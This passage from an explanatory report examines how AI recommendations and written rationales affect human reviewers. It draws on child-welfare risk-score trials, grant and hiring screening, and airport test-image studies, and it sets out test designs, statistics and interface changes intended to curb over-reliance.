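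The Allegheny studies examined an accidental fault after it had happened, whereas *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 children in a Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports and sent investigators to about 30% of the families. For a random half of the families, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years. The workers knew what kinds of information the model used but got no explanation of why a particular score was high or low.

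Grimon and Mills used hospital records to build an index of harm, combining injuries and five other kinds of visit that can indicate abuse or neglect. Access to the score reduced this index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Admissions for injuries fell by 21%, though that result was less certain (p = 0.068).

The score seems to have helped by prompting teams to think about the case. The improvement did not come from following the ranking, since teams investigated no more families than before and did not shift their visits towards children with high scores. Yet the investigators they sent found injuries in about 11% of children, compared with 6% when teams had no score. With a score available, the teams' notes more often mentioned custody, siblings and changes in the family's situation, perhaps because teams spent less effort piecing together the family's history.

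A strict ranking would also have had weaknesses. The model ranked a child who later entered care above one who did not about 76% of the time, so it misordered roughly one such pair in four. It did not use the new allegation. In their training, workers discussed the example of a child with no earlier record and a clear allegation of sexual abuse, whom the law required them to investigate regardless of the score.

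Ranks also don't show how far apart cases are in risk. The predicted chance of removal was below 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20, so it rose more between 15 and 20 than between 1 and 15.

Even a perfect prediction of risk would not be enough to decide who should get a visit. Of the children with the highest score, 30% had already had an investigation in the previous year, and another investigation might have done little for them. Grimon and Mills suggest that workers considered how much a visit would help as well as how much danger a child was in. Weighing the two is a subjective judgement, although anyone with the records can test the statistical model that produces the score.

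*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny. Access to a score increased services and foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the rest, and reduced later reports of maltreatment. Unlike the Colorado teams, the supervisors moved towards the ranking, and outcomes appeared to improve in Northampton too. How often staff agree with a score is therefore a poor guide to whether it helps them. However, later reports are a weaker measure of harm than hospital visits. In Colorado, harm recorded by hospitals fell while the number of new reports did not change significantly.

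*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares decisions made with and without scores in a county in the western United States, where a software accident let teams see scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. It covers about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023. Teams that could see scores investigated fewer low-risk families, but access had no effect on investigations of higher-risk ones. The effect was concentrated in the early months, so an organisation that measures reliance only at launch may be misled. Independent confirmation would be useful because Vaithianathan also led the development of the Colorado tool.

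### Papers and grant applications

Journals and funders face similar pressure, partly because AI has made it easier to write submissions. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,957 papers submitted to the journal *Organization Science* since 2021, and 10,389 reviews. Submissions rose by 42% after the release of ChatGPT, and papers that a detection program classed as heavily AI-written accounted for nearly all the rise. If a journal had time to consider 30 of every 100 papers closely before such a rise, the same time would now cover 30 of every 142, or 21%.

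The editorial did not test ranked lists with reasons, though an editor in that position might welcome one. It measured how AI had changed the papers and reviews that editors receive, and found that AI-written reviews covered a narrower range of topics than human ones, with more about theory and less about data. If a ranking system's rationales had the same slant, a paper with an elegant theory and a poor sample could stay high on the list without anyone being prompted to check the sample. A careful paper on an unfashionable question might fall below the cut-off for lacking theoretical novelty, and no reviewer would see its data.

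Grant applications raise the same problem, and the MIT Solve experiment only partly addresses it. Its screeners could advance as many proposals as they liked, so they never had to choose which of two decent ones to read. The programme officer working through a ranked queue of 2,000 proposals might never reach the one for well sensors.

### Why some workers catch errors

Hotline workers in Allegheny had several advantages over MIT Solve's screeners. De-Arteaga and colleagues point first to independent information. Workers had the details of the call and could look up the family's records, which were correct even when the score was not. Many had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Staff who start with the tool already in place may not develop the same skill.

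Time may matter too. MIT Solve's screeners had two and a half minutes for each proposal, whereas about a quarter of the Colorado discussions lasted at least 15 minutes. The score's benefits were concentrated in these long discussions. But complicated cases take longer to discuss, and a summary of the family's history may be most useful in those cases, so the trial doesn't show that extra time alone would help.

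The Colorado workers may also have made good use of their own information because they had no persuasive text to read. In the hiring experiment with interview ratings, participants knew what the AI system lacked, as the Colorado workers did, yet they agreed with it more often when they could read its reasoning. The comparison is only suggestive, because the Colorado workers were professionals who discussed real families in teams.

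Lack of an explanation can also make workers suspicious. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites a finding by Kawakami and colleagues that Allegheny's call screeners knew little about how the tool worked and considered it unreliable. Such distrust might have helped them overrule wrong scores but could equally have led them to ignore correct ones.

A rationale might have exposed the fault. If it had listed no earlier contact with child services for a family, a worker with a thick file on that family would have known at once that something was wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this is possible, but also that workers might have trusted the rationale and stopped examining the records. Their data can't show which would have happened, because no worker saw a rationale.

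The later child-protection studies can't show how written reasons affect decisions either. They compared decisions made with and without a score, and none compared a score alone with the same score plus reasons. A county could test this by showing reasons for a random half of families while keeping the scores unchanged, then comparing which families its workers investigate in each half.

To find out what happened to the cases it didn't see, an organisation would need a record that doesn't depend on the queue. The Colorado trial had one, since hospitals record injuries whether or not a social worker has visited. A foundation has no such record for proposals it never read, so it would have to fully read a random sample from the bottom of the list.

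## Testing reviewers for bias caused by rationales

The studies so far used other organisations' cases, staff and software, so they don't show how the clean-water foundation's own programme officers respond to rationales. The foundation would have to test this itself. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), a paper on hidden risks in AI systems, describes "fictional human oversight", in which a person formally reviews AI output but lacks the time, evidence or authority to do it properly. The paper recommends "explicit tests of reviewing power" instead of assurances that a human is in the loop.

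### Three versions of the same task

Suppose the foundation recruits 30 reviewers, both its own officers and outside readers. It randomly assigns ten to each of three groups, or arms, and gives each reviewer 40 past proposals from a larger pool. Reviewers in the no-AI arm see only the proposals. Those in the black-box arm also see the system's recommendations, and those in the rationale arm see the recommendations and the reasons for them. Everyone has the same time limits and instructions. The system's recommendation is right on 30 of each reviewer's proposals and wrong on 10, so each arm produces 300 decisions on proposals where the recommendation is right and 100 on proposals where it is wrong.

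The foundation could also assign conditions by proposal, so that every reviewer handles some proposals in each condition. This compares each reviewer's decisions across conditions, so the test needs fewer reviewers. But someone who has just read ten rationales may keep looking for the same faults in proposals that come without one.

The recommendations must be identical in the two AI arms. Marusich and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain its predictions in three styles, and found that changing the style also changed the prediction in 2 of 58 cases in one dataset and 3 of 58 in the other. They excluded those cases. The foundation can avoid the problem by generating and saving one recommendation and one rationale for each proposal, then hiding the rationale from the black-box arm.

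The reference verdicts should come from experts who have not seen the AI output. A rationale can persuade experts as well as officers, and if it persuaded the panel to accept a wrong recommendation, the test would count that recommendation as right. Old proposals that experts judged before the foundation bought the software are the easiest source, because a new panel of five experts spending half an hour each on 80 proposals would need 200 hours.

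The system's real mistakes make the best test cases, because their rationales contain the clues reviewers would have in practice. But if the system is wrong on one proposal in ten, a panel has to judge 200 proposals to find 20 mistakes. To get enough cases, the foundation can add seeded mistakes by telling the system to argue against the panel's verdict. Rationales written this way may be more persuasive or more strained than usual, so the foundation should report results for real and seeded mistakes separately.

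### What the black-box arm adds

Suppose reviewers without AI make the same mistake as the system on 25 of the 100 wrong recommendations. They follow 40 when they see only a black-box recommendation, and 56 when they also see a rationale. The figures in this example are invented.

Mistakes rose from 25 in the no-AI arm to 56 in the rationale arm. The black-box arm shows that 15 of the 31 extra mistakes came from seeing the recommendation at all. A foundation that compared only the other two arms might attribute all 31 to the rationales, but removing the rationales would prevent only 16. To prevent the other 15, the foundation would have to change when or whether officers see the recommendation.

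Without the no-AI arm, the foundation could learn that rationales make officers follow more wrong recommendations, but not whether officers would do better without AI help.

### Counting right and wrong decisions

A reviewer can follow or override each recommendation, and the result depends on what the reference verdict was.

| System recommends | Reference verdict | Reviewer follows | Reviewer overrides |
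|---|---|---|---|
| Advance | Advance | Right decision | False negative |
| Reject | Reject | Right decision | False positive |
| Reject | Advance | False negative | Productive override |
| Advance | Reject | False positive | Productive override |

The foundation should count false negatives and false positives separately. A strict system's mistakes will mostly be rejections, so nearly all the damage from over-reliance will be to good proposals that nobody reads in full.

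The next table gives the invented results. In the no-AI column, "followed" means that the reviewer's verdict matched a recommendation she had not seen.

| | No AI | Black-box recommendation | Recommendation with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed, of 300 | 210 | 240 (80%) | 264 (88%) |
| Wrong recommendations followed, of 100 | 25 | 40 (40%) | 56 (56%) |
| Productive overrides | – | 60 | 44 |
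| Accuracy | 71% | 75% | 77% |

Rationales raised reviewers' average accuracy from 75% to 77% across the 400 proposals. Compared with reviewers who saw black-box recommendations, those who saw rationales made 24 more right decisions where the system was right but 16 fewer where it was wrong, a drop of about a quarter in productive overrides. The system was right on 300 proposals, so a foundation that followed it blindly would have matched the 75% average of reviewers with black-box recommendations.

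Comparing reviewers with the system alone is worthwhile in real tests too. In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, about 30% of people were more accurate than the system when they saw its prediction alone or with a neutral rationale, compared with 23% when they saw persuasive rationales, though the difference was not statistically significant.

Accuracy also depends on how many wrong recommendations the organisers put into the test. Here, a quarter of the recommendations are wrong. If only a tenth were wrong in daily use, the same reviewers would be right 78% of the time without rationales and 84% with them. If 40% were wrong, rationales would reduce accuracy from 72% to 70%. The foundation should therefore recalculate accuracy with the system's real error rate before deciding.

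### Discernment and readiness to accept

Reviewers with rationales followed more right recommendations and more wrong ones. They may have become worse at telling the two apart, or just readier to say yes. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to separate these possibilities, gives a measure of each. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to AI recommendations with two formulas:

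d′ = *z*(share of right recommendations followed) − *z*(share of wrong recommendations followed)

c = −½ × [*z*(share of right recommendations followed) + *z*(share of wrong recommendations followed)]

The function *z*, which any spreadsheet can calculate, converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. The measure d′ represents discernment and is 0 when a reviewer follows right and wrong recommendations equally often. The measure c represents readiness to accept recommendations and is negative when the reviewer leans towards accepting them and positive when she leans towards rejecting them.

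For the black-box arm, *z*(0.80) is 0.842 and *z*(0.40) is −0.253:

d′ = 0.842 + 0.253 ≈ 1.10

c = −½ × (0.842 − 0.253) ≈ −0.29

For the rationale arm, *z*(0.88) is 1.175 and *z*(0.56) is 0.151:

d′ = 1.175 − 0.151 ≈ 1.02

c = −½ × (1.175 + 0.151) ≈ −0.66

The rationales made officers much more willing to accept the system's recommendations but barely changed their ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones. The foundation might have achieved much the same effect by telling officers to trust the system more.

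If a reviewer follows all or none of the recommendations of one kind, *z* becomes infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number followed and 1 to the total, as in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones. A reviewer who followed none of ten wrong recommendations would then have a share of 0.5 ÷ 11, or 4.5%.

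Berger and colleagues count only the cases in which the person at first disagreed with the AI, since agreeing with a view one already holds is hardly reliance. When people don't record a first answer, they estimate it from the no-AI arm:

share persuaded = (share who follow with AI − share who match without AI) ÷ (1 − share who match without AI)

In the invented test, black-box recommendations persuaded (0.40 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or 20%, of the reviewers who would have avoided the system's mistake, while recommendations with rationales persuaded 41%. For correct recommendations, the shares were 33% and 60%. Calculated from these shares, d′ rises slightly from 0.41 to 0.47 instead of falling, and c drops from 0.64 to −0.02. Readiness to accept recommendations increases greatly under both definitions, but whether discernment rises or falls slightly depends on the definition. The foundation should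 choose one before it sees the results.

Berger and colleagues analysed about 41,800 decisions from ten datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer and fake videos. People who initially disagreed with the AI accepted its advice 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. This gives a d′ (how well they distinguished right advice from wrong) of about 0.43 and a c (their bias towards rejecting advice) of about 0.63. Four of the datasets included explanations, which had no consistent effect on either measure. Most of those explanations highlighted words or showed similar examples, so the result may not apply to paragraph-length rationales.

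### How many decisions the test needs

A small test can miss a real effect. The usual formula for comparing two shares, *p*₁ and *p*₂, gives the number of decisions needed in each arm:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. For a rise in over-reliance from 40% to 56%:

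*n* = 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.2464) ÷ 0.0256 ≈ 149

All the decisions counted must be on wrong recommendations. The hypothetical test has only 100 such decisions per arm and would detect the rise about 63% of the time, so a result of "no significant difference" would be weak evidence that there was no rise.

The formula also assumes that every decision is independent, and decisions by the same person are not. A trusting reviewer will tend to follow most of her ten wrong recommendations. To allow for this, the foundation should multiply the number by

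1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the number of wrong recommendations per reviewer and ρ measures how alike one person's decisions are, from 0 for no more alike than anyone else's to 1 for identical. With ten wrong recommendations each and a ρ of 0.1, the requirement rises from 149 to 283 decisions per arm, or from 15 reviewers to 29. A short pilot would give a rough value for ρ.

Decisions about the same proposal are not independent either, which was also a problem in the MIT Solve experiment. The foundation should therefore draw test cases from a larger pool than any one reviewer sees.

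Few foundations have the 58 reviewers needed for two arms, let alone the 87 needed for three. Those with fewer can assign conditions by case, combine results from several funding rounds, or settle for detecting only large effects. Detecting a rise from 40% to 70%, for example, takes about 40 decisions per arm before the adjustment for reviewers.

A modest test can show that rationales make officers more compliant, but it will rarely show that they make officers less discerning. Even if all 800 decisions in the two AI arms were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change in discernment (d′) would run from −0.50 to +0.36, so the test could not establish whether the rationales had helped or harmed it. The interval for the change in readiness to accept (c) would run from −0.58 to −0.16, which excludes zero.

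### Lessons from seeded cases at airports

Airports have long used seeded cases to test baggage screeners. Software inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices it. The screener gets immediate feedback, then examines the bag again without the inserted image, so the test doesn't stop her from finding a real weapon.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million such tests of 728 screeners at a European airport, where software inserted threat images into 2.9% of bags. Screeners who scored well on these tests were also more likely to catch auditors who tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security in nearly 1,200 covert tests. Seeded cases there measure something about real performance, although a proposal's merit is less clear-cut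 than whether a bag contains a knife.

About 100 inserted images per person gave a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. A standard formula gives the reliability of a test that is *k* times as long as one with reliability *r*:

new reliability = *k* × *r* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*]

If programme officers' scores varied in the same way as airport screeners' scores, a test with ten seeded cases (*k* = 0.1) would have a reliability of only 0.19. About four fifths of the variation between officers would be due to chance. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when scores have consequences for individuals, which would require about 170 seeded cases per officer. If 2.9% of cases were seeded, as at the airport, an officer who screened 400 proposals a year would see about 12. The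 foundation can use the combined results to judge its review procedure, but should not use individual results to rank or discipline officers.

The airport's screeners knew that the software was monitoring them. The foundation could likewise tell officers that some cases are tests without saying which. Officers will then probably take more care in every arm, so their error rates will be lower than usual. The difference between arms should be less affected, but it may shrink if officers put the extra care into checking rationales. The foundation should also withhold feedback until the end, because officers who learn after each case that the system was wrong will trust its next recommendation less.

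Concealing which cases are tests doesn't work if the test cases look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 images with inserted weapons. The screeners judged that 34% of the images contained visible flaws or implausible scenes, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the weapon was inserted among loose items in a tray and 8% when it was inserted into a bag. A screener may learn to look for flaws in the image instead of weapons. An officer could similarly learn to recognise a seeded rationale by its length or tone, so the foundation should generate seeded rationales with the same software and in the same format as ordinary ones.

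Test cases also have to be replaced, because officers discuss odd cases with one another and a seeded rejection can't test officers who remember it. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year. A foundation with a pool of 80 proposals would need to replace them much faster, perhaps after every team has seen them once. If the test uses real past proposals, officers may recognise the applicants. If the results are public, the language model may also have learned them in training and give unusually accurate recommendations. Synthetic proposals, or real ones with the details changed, avoid both problems but are harder to make convincing.

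*Human review*, audit guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, similarly suggests "mystery shopping" exercises with deliberately misleading information as one way to make sure that human review is meaningful. The ICO also expects organisations to document their sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and tolerance for error, so a foundation that has planned a test properly will already have much of this documentation.

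### When the experts disagree

Panel members should judge each proposal independently before discussing it, so that the foundation can see how much they agree. A proposal that all five experts want to advance is a much more reliable test case than one they advance by three votes to two.

Errors in the reference verdict make reviewers look worse than they are. Suppose that a fifth of the recommendations the panel calls wrong are actually correct, and that reviewers follow these as often as they follow other correct recommendations. The measured rate of over-reliance would be 48% instead of 40% without rationales, and 62% instead of 56% with them. But the difference between the two rates would shrink only from 16 points to about 14, because the same flawed verdicts apply to both. An imperfect panel's verdicts are therefore more useful for comparing two ways of presenting recommendations than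 for measuring how often reviewers make mistakes.

Dropping disputed cases would make the scores cleaner but could hide the problem, because rationales had the most influence on borderline proposals in the MIT Solve experiment. The foundation should report unanimous and divided cases separately. When a case is split three to two, following the system is hardly a mistake, so it is more useful to measure how much the verdict depends on which argument the officer read.

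### Decisions with no agreed answer

To measure this dependence, the foundation can give randomly chosen officers opposite rationales for the same proposal. Half read a recommendation to reject the well sensors because the maintenance plan is thin, and half read a recommendation to advance them because the plan is adequate for a pilot. No reference verdict is necessary. The measure is

sway = share who reject after a recommendation to reject − share who reject after a recommendation to advance

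If the text had no influence, the sway would be zero. To find what the rationale adds, the foundation also needs to measure the sway of black-box recommendations, which give no rationale, and subtract it.

In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) ran such a test by asking 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway tram that would otherwise kill five people. ChatGPT had given opposite answers to this question on different occasions. Each participant read one of these answers, either with its argument or with only the advice. Some knew the advice came from ChatGPT, and others thought it came from a moral advisor.

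Among participants who knew the advice came from ChatGPT and read an argument, 70% approved of the push when ChatGPT recommended it and 27% when it advised against it, a gap of 43 points. Without an argument, the figures were 77% and 23%, a gap of 54 points. The argument made no statistically significant difference. Without the groups that received only the advice, the researchers might have attributed the effect of the advice to the argument.

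Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing a painful dilemma welcome any advice that lets them escape it. Programme officers feel less distress when choosing between proposals, which may be one reason rationales did make the AI's advice more influential in the MIT Solve experiment. Funders can more safely use Krügel and colleagues' method to test grant reviewers than assume they will get the same result.

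A rationale can legitimately influence an officer by drawing attention to a fact the officer had missed. The two rationales should therefore mention the same facts and differ only in the weight they give them. The foundation should also use closed cases, because in open cases half the applicants would face a rationale commissioned in advance to argue against them.

Another test changes only a candidate's name or group, as Karvonen and Marks did to find bias in models' hiring decisions. To test reviewers for bias, an employer would keep the recommendation and rationale fixed, change the name on the CV, and give each reviewer only one version. It could then see whether a phrase such as "less aligned with the team" harms some candidates more than others. If adding the rationale lowered the interview rate by 5 points under one name and 12 under another, the difference between the two effects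 would be 7 points. Detecting that difference takes about four times as many decisions as detecting a 7-point difference in interview rates between two groups. Karvonen and Marks tested only models, so the case for using this design on rationales rests on its logic.

A third test would estimate how many rejections were mistakes. The foundation would advance a random sample of rejected proposals without telling the judges at the next stage which they are. Suppose it advances 50 of 1,000 rejected proposals and the judges shortlist 6 of them. That suggests that about 12% of the rejections were mistakes by the judges' standard, with a plausible range of roughly 6 to 24%. To see whether rationales affect this rate, the foundation would compare proposals that officers rejected with a rationale on the screen with those they rejected without one.

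This design also follows from general reasoning about random samples. It works without a special panel, and if some projects win funding, the foundation can follow them for years. However, it takes up applicants' and judges' time, and 50 proposals may yield too few successes to compare two arms. It would be unacceptable wherever advancing a case at random could injure someone, for example by letting a suspect component into an aircraft.

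### Why easier measures mislead

The rate at which reviewers agree with the system, which many organisations will be tempted to track, does not show how accurate their decisions are. In the invented test, agreement rises from 70% without rationales to 80% with them, which a manager could read as growing confidence or growing carelessness. Reviewers who followed all 300 right recommendations and only 20 wrong ones would also agree 80% of the time, but they would be right on 95% of proposals instead of 77%.

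Questionnaires about trust or satisfaction measure attitudes, which Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish from reliance. Officers may sincerely praise a system because it saves them time.

A rationale can also raise people's ratings of advice without making them more likely to follow it. In Krügel and colleagues' experiment, people who followed ChatGPT's advice rated its plausibility at 4.31 out of 6 when it came with an argument and 3.49 when it did not, but the argument did not make participants overall more likely to follow the advice.

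*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether highly rated rationales lead to better judgements. A statistical model forecast a household's weekly electricity use, and two language models described the weights behind each forecast in prose. In an earlier study, rationales of this kind had scored between 4 and 5 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and coherence. The same two language models, standing in for human readers, then did five tasks, including estimating how far off a forecast was and predicting how it would change if the inputs changed. Because all 2,730 judgements came from these models, the results are only suggestive about people.

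The rationales did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. In one experiment, some judges read a rationale written for a different forecast. They estimated the error correctly 45.8% of the time, compared with 47.9% for those who read the proper rationale and 45.0% for those who read none. Their average confidence was 3.90 out of 5, compared with 3.95 for judges with the proper rationale and 3.81 for judges with none. Having a rationale seems to have affected their confidence more than its content did.

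In another task, the researchers made some forecasts unreliable by corrupting their input data, and the judges had to flag them. The judges caught 30% of these without rationales and 15% with them. With rationales, they also accepted more of the sound forecasts, 98% compared with 95%. By the formulas above, d′ hardly changed, from 1.12 to 1.09, while c fell from −1.08 to −1.58. As in the invented test, the rationales mainly made the judges more willing to accept any forecast. A quality score for the text could not have revealed this, because the rationales described the corrupted data fluently and accurately.

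### What employers' own trials leave out

Some employers already run trials of their hiring software, usually by comparing its choices with those of their staff. IT Brew's *How to ensure AI tools aren't filtering out good IT candidates* describes a six-month trial at the consultancy West Monroe, in which recruiters selected candidates by hand while an AI tool from the company Gem searched separately. The tool left out people the recruiters preferred, and West Monroe worked with Gem to adjust it to the recruiters' standards. The firm runs similar tests twice a year.

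Comparing a tool's choices with recruiters' choices can catch a tool that overlooks suitable candidates before it does much harm. But West Monroe's trial treated the recruiters' choices as the standard, so it could not show whether the tool was right about any of the candidates they disagreed on. Once Gem had adjusted the tool to match the recruiters' choices, later agreement would be higher even if those choices were biased. The recruiters and the tool also worked separately, so the trial could not show how recruiters behave when they see the tool's recommendation, with or without reasons. West Monroe could learn more at little extra cost by asking a panel to judge the disputed candidates without knowing whether the recruiters or the tool had picked them.

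Clark's *What if the HR department's AI prefers resumes written by AI?* describes a smaller trial at the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Staff cut 178 applications for an IT job to about a dozen, which an AI agent then scored. The agent's top candidates differed from the staff's, partly because the agent favoured glossy applications with achievements that seemed too good to be true. The firm hired someone the agent had not ranked highest.

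The head of HR suggested that the agent may have taken signs of AI use in a CV as evidence of AI skills, which the job required. Clark also cites a working paper that simulated hiring for 24 jobs. Candidates whose CVs were written by the same language model that the recruiter used were 23 to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than candidates whose CVs were written by people. This is evidence of which CVs the software favours, not of how recruiters respond to its reasons.

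Addleshaw Goddard's trial could not show whether the agent would have picked out a good candidate from the 160 or so whom staff had already rejected, because the agent never scored them. The successful hire doesn't prove that the staff's list was better either, since nobody can know how the agent's top-scoring candidate would have done in the job. Clark doesn't mention whether staff saw the agent's list before they made their own. Unless they did, the trial can't show whether the agent influenced them, and even if they did, it shows only that they resisted the agent in one case where its top-scoring candidates looked suspicious. To measure that influence, the firm would have to give several recruiters the same applications and the agent's scores, but show the agent's reasons to only a random half of them.

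## What reviewers are shown, and in what order

The clean-water foundation's officers currently see the proposal, the recommendation and the rationale together. If a test shows that they follow too many wrong recommendations, the foundation could show these in a different order, add something to the rationale or leave something out. Researchers have tried all three changes, though mostly on tasks with right answers.

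### Judging first, waiting or asking

The best-known change is to require the officer to record her own verdict before the software shows her any AI output, and to let her revise it afterwards. She can't anchor on a recommendation she hasn't seen, and a disagreement gives her a reason to look again. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, when the AI was wrong, people who saw no AI suggestion made the same mistake less often than people who saw one. Tutors who saw only the AI's label were wrong in 66% of these cases, and people recruited online in 76%.

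In two milder versions, the software either briefly delays the AI output or shows it only when the officer clicks a button. Researchers call all three *cognitive forcing functions* because they interrupt a quick judgement and make the person think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where staff may have to complete a checklist or consider another diagnosis before they continue.

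Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI recommendations. They analysed the decisions of 199 people who replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrate in photographed meals with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI system suggested replacements and estimated how much carbohydrate each would save. In a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the main ingredient, so its suggestion was wrong. Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds or ask to see it.

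When the system was wrong, participants picked the right ingredient 49% of the time without AI, 8% when they saw the suggestion immediately, and 27% with a forcing function. The forcing function therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions. It also reduced how often participants followed the wrong suggestion, from 64% to 48%.

Average accuracy rose only from 56% to 57%. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that the forcing functions also made people follow correct suggestions less often. The published averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the suggestion was correct. On these figures, forcing raises overall accuracy only if the system is wrong more than about a fifth of the time, although rounding makes that threshold rough.

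The three forcing functions did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer judging first to a 30-second wait. Participants found the forcing functions more complex, and they tended to like a design less the better they did with it when the system's suggestion was wrong. People who enjoy hard thinking gained more. When the system was wrong, their share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient and the best replacement) rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant.

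Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations in judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Experts may also stick too firmly to a verdict they have recorded. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) summarises two studies of radiologists, by Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues and by Gaube and colleagues. Radiologists who judged first made less use of the AI's advice, even though the AI was more accurate.

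An officer who reaches a verdict before seeing the AI's recommendation can still be swayed by a persuasive rationale. The medical students in Wuhan all answered first, but many still abandoned right answers after seeing wrong recommendations, especially when those came with a rationale.

Showing the same text gradually rather than all at once seems to make little difference. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people who already had an AI recommendation also read analyses written by a language model, either one after another or all together. Neither arrangement significantly changed their accuracy or their reliance on the AI. Another option is to show part of an explanation and let the reader work out the rest, which *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested on finding shortest routes and correcting spelling. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation,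 but full explanations reduced it more, probably because they were easy to check, unlike a full case against the well sensors.

For the foundation, the main drawback of judging first is the reading time. A verdict recorded after a two-minute skim is of little use, and spending 30 minutes on each of 2,000 proposals would take 1,000 hours. The foundation could ask for first verdicts only where the system would reject a proposal on a subjective criterion. At the MIT Solve rate, that would be about 708 proposals, or 354 hours. But officers would soon notice that a request for a first verdict meant "reject", so the software would have to request first verdicts on some other proposals too.

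Officers also need time after the AI output appears. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Too Late to Prune*, gave teams of three a language model for 15 minutes of a product-design task, either while they collected ideas or while they chose among them. Experts rated the products of teams with early access as clearly more creative. Teams with late access did no better than teams without AI, and often pasted the model's output into their submission without discussing it. These teams used AI for ideas rather than verdicts, but an officer who has already made up her mind may give a late rationale just as little thought.

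### Reasons on both sides

With a two-sided rationale, the officer still sees "reject", followed by a case for rejecting the well sensors and a case for advancing them. The second case should make her less likely to assume that one good argument covers everything relevant.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this on school leavers, with 25 people in each of five conditions. Each person judged whether a language model's answers to eight hard science and mathematics problems were correct. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers chose problems that participants could follow but probably not solve. For the two-sided version, they asked a model for up to 250 words on why the answer might be right and up to 250 on why it might be wrong. The last two columns of the table show discernment and readiness to accept, calculated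 from the published shares.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment (d′) | Readiness to accept (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasons for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

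In Palod and colleagues' study, only the two-sided rationale greatly improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones without making them more likely to accept answers overall than people who saw the bare answer. One-sided reasons made people much more likely to accept. The paper's conclusion that only the two-sided rationale genuinely improved discernment is broader than its figures support, because the full chain of thought did as well on discernment, and the summary also raised acceptance of right answers while lowering acceptance of wrong ones.

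Even this is uncertain, because each condition produced only about 100 decisions on wrong answers. Reliably detecting a fall from 54.2% to 46.9% would take about 730 such decisions per condition, by the sample-size formula used earlier.

Two-sided rationales can also fail because a model will write objections to anything. In one of the paper's examples, the model had solved a calculus problem correctly, but the case against its answer lists mistakes a student might make, such as forgetting to halve a result, none of which appear in the solution. Two-sided rationales also double the officer's reading, and an officer who reads objections this weak every day will learn to skip them.

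Nobody seems to have tried two-sided rationales on a subjective criterion. Adding a written case for advancing a proposal might restore some of the benefit of the doubt that reviewers stop giving when they see only a case for rejection. But it might achieve little where one failed criterion is enough to reject a proposal, as at MIT Solve.

### Links to the passages relied on

The software can link each claim to the passage that supports it. A link beside "The maintenance plan is thin", for example, would open page nine. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of research on how people deal with AI errors, argue that sources make an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may just make it feel complete.

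The main evidence comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual questions. These participants looked for sources and became suspicious when an explanation contradicted itself. In the main experiment, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with access to prepared responses from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it included an explanation and whether it included clickable sources.

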